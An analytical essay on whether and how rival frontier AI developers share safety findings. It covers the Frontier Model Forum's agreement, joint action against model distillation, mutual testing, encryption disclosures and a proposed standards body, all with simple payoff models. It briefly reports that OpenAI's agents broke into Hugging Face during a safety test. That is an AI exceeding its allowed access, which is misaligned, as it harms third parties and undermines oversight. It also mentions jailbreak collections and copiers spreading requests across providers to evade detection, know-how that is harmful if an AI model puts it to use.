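VirusTotal's rule would have put less pressure on a leader, but no company could easily reproduce the combined verdicts of dozens of others. Complying also revealed little, since a contributor disclosed which files its scanner flagged but not how the scanner worked. An AI club could limit disclosure in the same way by letting members submit models for testing against A's private collection of attacks. B and C would learn which attacks succeeded on their models, and A would not have to hand over the whole collection.

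### Learning and loss

Across these cases, a firm's size does little to predict whether it will share unless we also know what it could learn. Large American equipment lenders lacked information on small borrowers and joined PayNet early. The Australian majors already had most of the information in their market and held back until the government threatened them. The eight American banks could learn from one another and formed a group of their own.

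It is harder to tell how much the fear of competitive loss contributes. A firm may stay out because it fears its rivals or because it sees nothing worth having, and outsiders can't tell which from its absence. Of the cases here, only the PayNet study measures the two separately. The switch rate in a lender's home markets reflects what it could lose, and the rate in the markets it could enter reflects what it could learn. Typical differences in these rates changed the time a lender took to join by 39 and 35 per cent respectively, so both mattered to a similar degree.

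If AI developers behave like those lenders, a club could attract its leader by teaching it more or by limiting what rivals can do with its findings. Teaching it more is difficult when the other members have only 20 findings between them. Limiting rivals' use of its findings is more promising, because that depends on how the club handles A's findings, not on how much B and C know.

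## What frontier AI developers have shared, and with whom

The Frontier Model Forum tries to control how rival developers use one another's findings. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use information shared under their March 2025 agreement only to make AI safer and more secure. The Forum says the permitted uses include testing models, blocking attacks and preparing for emergencies.

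A rule like this could matter a great deal to A, the developer with 80 findings. In an earlier example, A went from a loss of 28 to a gain of 4 when its rivals could use its findings only for repairs. But safety and sales are hard to separate. The Forum lets members use what they learn to train models that have known safety gaps, and a chatbot that no longer discloses customers' data is both safer and easier to sell.

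### Six companies and a voluntary agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and its members took 20 months to agree on how to share information. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lawyers and technical experts spent about a year of that time working out what the companies could tell one another and what legal protection they needed.

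The Forum also took the easier step of alerting researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and when OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up very little by this, because they were making the information public anyway.

The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws in a model, such as jailbreaks or weaknesses that let somebody corrupt its training data.
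- *Threats* are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, along with clues about who is responsible.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared information of all these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and have used it to make their models safer. The shared information has also helped the Forum write guidance and build test data for questions about biology and computer security that either a student or an attacker might ask.

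The update contains no figures, and the Forum could have written much the same thing if one company had supplied nearly everything and the other five had only read it. The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum mentions no minimum contribution. If members can read without contributing, A can learn its rivals' 20 findings without sharing anything.

The Forum also planned to try sharing with companies outside it, starting with other frontier developers, and was still working on this in May 2026. Each company added is another rival that learns the leading firm's findings, but also a place where an accident could start.

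### Nobody publishes who gives what

Olson and Zeckhauser could test their theory on NATO because governments publish their defence budgets. Nobody can run the same test on the Forum, because its announcements do not break down fees or findings by company, and American law lets a trade association of its kind leave its contributors' names out of its public tax return. The 2023 return, reproduced on the website Siviq, includes totals such as the $500,000 owed to the Forum at the end of the year.

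The Forum's director gave one larger figure to a US House committee in June 2026, putting the Forum's funding for research on AI security and evaluation at more than $10 million (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Even if the six members had supplied $10 million equally, each would have paid about $1.7 million over nearly three years. That is less than the $2.8 million A needed in the running example to break even on a single exchange, with findings valued at only $100,000 each.

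Fees would not show which company shares the most, because the one that pays the least might supply the most findings. The Forum could publish how many findings each member submitted and how many of those led another member to fix something. These counts would reveal little about any individual flaw, but they would show whether a leader is supplying much of what the group learns or holding back.

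### Three rivals against the companies that copy them

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum about attempts to copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The copying is done by *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Distillation can be legitimate, and Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year for a similar use of its Gemini model. The three companies were trying to stop Chinese competitors from doing it without permission. Tech Brew reported that American officials estimated such copying costs developers billions of dollars in profit a year.

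In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI reported in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* that six Chinese developers had extracted answers from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said the developers spread their requests over several providers so that no single one would detect them.

Sharing account information is unusually valuable because it can reveal copying that no developer would detect alone. Suppose each developer investigates a group of accounts only when it can link at least 100 of them, for instance through shared payment details. A copier opens 240 accounts, divided equally among three developers. Each developer sees only 80, so none investigates. If they combine their lists, they see all 240 and can close them. Even the best-informed developer learns a lot from the others,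 because its own list wasn't enough to act on.

Other considerations also favour sharing by the leader, A. If A alone blocked the copiers, they could copy B's model and still sell a cheap product that competes with A's, so A gains when B is better protected. A loses little by explaining how it detects copiers, since few customers choose a chatbot because its maker is good at this. If copying cost the three developers $3 billion a year in total and pooling their information prevented a tenth of that loss, together they would save $300 million a year.

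The obvious losers are the Chinese developers and the customers who would have bought their cheaper models. American developers could also hurt honest customers by blocking intermediaries that both those customers and the copiers use to reach American models.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not a member of the Forum. If the members block the copiers and SpaceXAI does not learn how to do the same, the copiers can turn to Grok. The members therefore have a selfish reason to share at least this kind of information with an outsider.

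Meserole told the committee that copying is also a safety problem, because a copied model gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. He may well be right, but the companies would want to stop the copying even if it endangered nobody. Their cooperation shows that fierce rivals can share information quickly when they are losing money to the same opponent, but it is weaker evidence that one of them would share a finding that mainly protects the public.

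### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and they published the results that August. Each company got an outside assessment of its models and, in return, accepted that a competitor would describe the models' faults in public.

A developer can do this without handing over its stock of findings or its private tests, so it gives away less than it would in a club that required full sharing. The exchange can still be uneven. Suppose A's and B's models each have 50 failures. A's team finds 80 per cent of the failures in any model it examines, and B's team finds 30 per cent. A has already found 40 failures in its own model, and B's team finds 3 of the remaining 10. B has found 15 in its own, and A's team finds 28 of the remaining 35. If A loses 0.3 for each failure it reports to B, as before,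 it gains 3 and loses 8.4.

If both teams found 60 per cent, each would have 20 failures left in its own model and would learn of 12 from the other. Each would lose 3.6, for a net gain of 8.4. Mutual testing suits developers whose teams are about equally good, which may be why these two tried it with each other. (The example assumes that a team is no better or worse at finding the failures that the other missed. A weaker team that looks in unusual places could be worth much more to A.)

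### Lending a model to defenders

Anthropic let outsiders use Mythos, the unreleased model behind its April 2026 announcement about software flaws. Its programme, Project Glasswing, aims to help trusted security specialists find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. OpenAI had introduced a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, two months earlier.

A developer that lends a model keeps it on its own computers and can end the loan at any time, but it cannot take back a finding once it has shared it. It can also choose borrowers that do not sell AI models. Its competitive loss from lending is therefore small, though there is still some loss because users talk about what a model can do.

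Repairing the software benefits its makers and everyone who uses it, including rival AI developers. Organisations without security specialists benefit less directly. Meserole expected AI-assisted attacks to do the most harm to small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. These operators may have nobody who could use a borrowed model, so they have to wait for their suppliers to send repairs.

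### Two discoveries about encryption

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that independent cryptographers did not consider the attack practical. Anthropic published the research, so rivals and other experts could study it for free.

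Anthropic and OpenAI published the joint statement of 5 December about other weaknesses (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found flaws in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They had told the American government, and they told the public there was no immediate threat, but they withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

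Neither the companies nor the government identified the affected standards. Without that information, increasingly alarming rumours spread, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged that week, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Cryptocurrency owners therefore bore some of the losses from the partial disclosure, although a full one might have cost them more.

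Defenders could act on the warning without the missing details, because they already had a remedy that works whatever the exact weakness: moving to the newer post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule. With a jailbreak, however, B may be unable to block a prompt that A refuses to describe. A warning without details therefore protects others only if they already know how to respond.

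Rivals also learn where to look from a bare warning. Suppose a research group could spend $50 million searching for weaknesses in current cryptography, and success would be worth $200 million to it. If it thinks it has a 10 per cent chance, the search is worth $20 million on average, so it does not search. After the two companies' announcement, it may put its chances at 50 per cent. The search is then worth $100 million on average, so the group goes ahead, even though the companies revealed none of their methods.

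It is hard to tell why the companies shared what they did. Anthropic published the unusable attack but withheld the discovery that somebody might use. It may have done so to protect the public or to protect a valuable lead, since the most dangerous findings may also reveal the most about a model. It is also unclear from the statement whether Anthropic and OpenAI had found the same weaknesses or shown each other their work. If they had found the same ones, neither would have lost anything by sharing them with the other.

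Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential, and the White House publicised the joint statement. In that statement, the companies also argued against calls to restrict American companies' cryptographic research. Prompt reporting may have helped them keep their freedom to continue that research. If so, their reward for sharing came from the government rather than from rivals.

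### Dario Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Amodei wanted leading developers to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said OpenAI would do the same.

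Evaluators do not sell chatbots, so a developer can show them its findings without giving up much competitive advantage. If the same evaluators worked inside both A and B, they might notice a fault in B that A had fixed months before. They could help B only if A's confidentiality rules let them speak. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, pointed out that until the companies make their commitments firm and public, they control the evaluators' access and can take it away.

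Amodei also hoped that the leading developers would agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of AI progress, with help from the American and other democratic governments. Under these proposals, companies would give evaluators access and follow the same rules, but they would not have to share their accumulated findings with one another.

### A standards body for the leaders

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a standards body before the essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 proposed an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful systems before their release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate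 themselves, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively called their planned AI safety group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). It would write rules on how developers test models before release and report accidents, and on how outside auditors qualify. It was still unclear what power the group would have to enforce them when Stan (2026) described the plan in late September in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

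李 (2026) gives more details in a Chinese account, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The working group had not decided whether the body would test models itself or how it would divide the work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some models. The group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or the many developers of open-source models. They could come under the standards later if their models reached a capability threshold that the body itself would define.

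Some people in the industry feared that this would make it harder for new competitors to enter and leave open-source developers with no say in the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but objected to letting a few companies with similar commercial interests write them. Cohere competes with those companies, so he has a commercial interest too.

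Smaller developers have reason to fear the cost of complying. Suppose testing and auditing a model costs $20 million. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on each model, while one with revenue of $200 million would spend 10%. Because the first round is narrow in scope, most small developers would avoid this cost for a while, but they would also have no part in writing rules they might later have to follow.

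Control over the rules is one way to reward a leading firm, and this plan would give three leading firms much of that control. They had first wanted a body with federal oversight, which would have given them less control. They fell back on self-regulation after a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. According to 李, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

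It is also unclear how much the body would do to spread knowledge. Its incident rules could make developers report failures that have already caused trouble, but nothing in the reported plans would make A disclose the 80 failures it found in its own laboratory.

### How far ahead the leader is

The test scores in Meserole's testimony give some idea of the gap between developers in the spring of 2026. At the start of the year, the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI scored around 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. Anthropic then reported 93 per cent for Mythos. Mythos was also the first model to complete every task in CyBench, which tests the ability to find and exploit security flaws.

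Anthropic did not stay ahead on every measure for long. By the end of April, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute. Across a range of tasks, it also had the highest success rate relative to the amount of text it processed. Anthropic's jump was also smaller than it looked, because researchers had forecast in early 2025 that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 87 per cent by early 2026.

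So the leading developers were close together at the start of the year, and a few months later which one led depended on the test. The cryptographic discoveries also suggest a small gap, since unreleased models at both Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses within "recent months". If the lead changes hands this often, a leader has more reason to share, as the rotating-lead calculation showed. But a handful of results from one spring cannot establish how often it changes, and none of the leading models came from the Forum's three other members.

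A developer can lead in capability without leading in findings. A more capable model helps, though, because it can reveal dangers that weaker models do not yet pose and can search for flaws by itself.

But each of the Forum's three kinds of information could have a different leader. The best testing team might know the most vulnerabilities, the company with the most users might know the most threats, and the company with the most capable model might know the most about dangerous capabilities. Sharing would then be much easier. Suppose there are 100 findings of each kind, and each of three developers holds 80 of one kind, 15 of another and 5 of the third. If the club covered only vulnerabilities, the leading developer would have a net loss of 28 and stay out. If it covered all three kinds, each developer would share 100 findings and learn 200. Telling two rivals what it knew would lose it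 60, leaving a net gain of 140.

A broad agreement can therefore survive where narrow ones would fail, as long as no developer leads in everything. If A held 80 of each kind of information, joining the broad club would triple A's loss to 84. The Forum deliberately keeps its agreement narrow so that members share useful information, but it should think carefully before dropping any of the three kinds.

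### Filling in the ledger

The public record is most informative about K, the cost of preparing information. The agreement took about a year of legal and technical work, which the members do not have to repeat for every finding. They still disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver. Amodei wanted the government to grant one to leading developers, but OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for it. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, especially about copying.

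Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption. It would let AI companies tell one another about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Supporters had added it to the annual defence bill by September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), but any AI proposal had only a slim chance of passing before the end of the year. An exemption would lower K without changing what a leader loses to its rivals.

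There is some evidence about S, the gain from safer rivals. Copying gives each developer a financial reason to want the others better protected, and accidents may too. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. According to 李, the incident added to the urgency behind the standards body, so Google and Anthropic were responding in part to a competitor's failure. But researchers had also resigned with public warnings that month, and nobody has measured how much one company's accident harms the others.

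Ownership adds a little more to S. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. If one member owned 15 per cent of another and gave it a finding that shifted $10 million of profit to that company, the owner would get back $1.5 million through its shares. The company that received the investment gets nothing back this way when it shares a finding with its investor.

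No public document shows one developer paying another for safety findings. The visible rewards for sharing are government approval and, if the standards body goes ahead, influence over the rules.

We can only guess at L, what the leader learns, and D, what it loses to competitors. To estimate L, we would need to know how many of the findings in the Forum's exchange were new to the member that contributed the most. D is even harder to observe, because companies don't announce the findings they withhold. The developers have mostly shared sensitive knowledge with governments, evaluators and security specialists, and have told rivals mainly about common enemies. We would expect this pattern if D were large, but a developer that cared only about keeping dangerous information from people who would misuse it might choose many of the same recipients.
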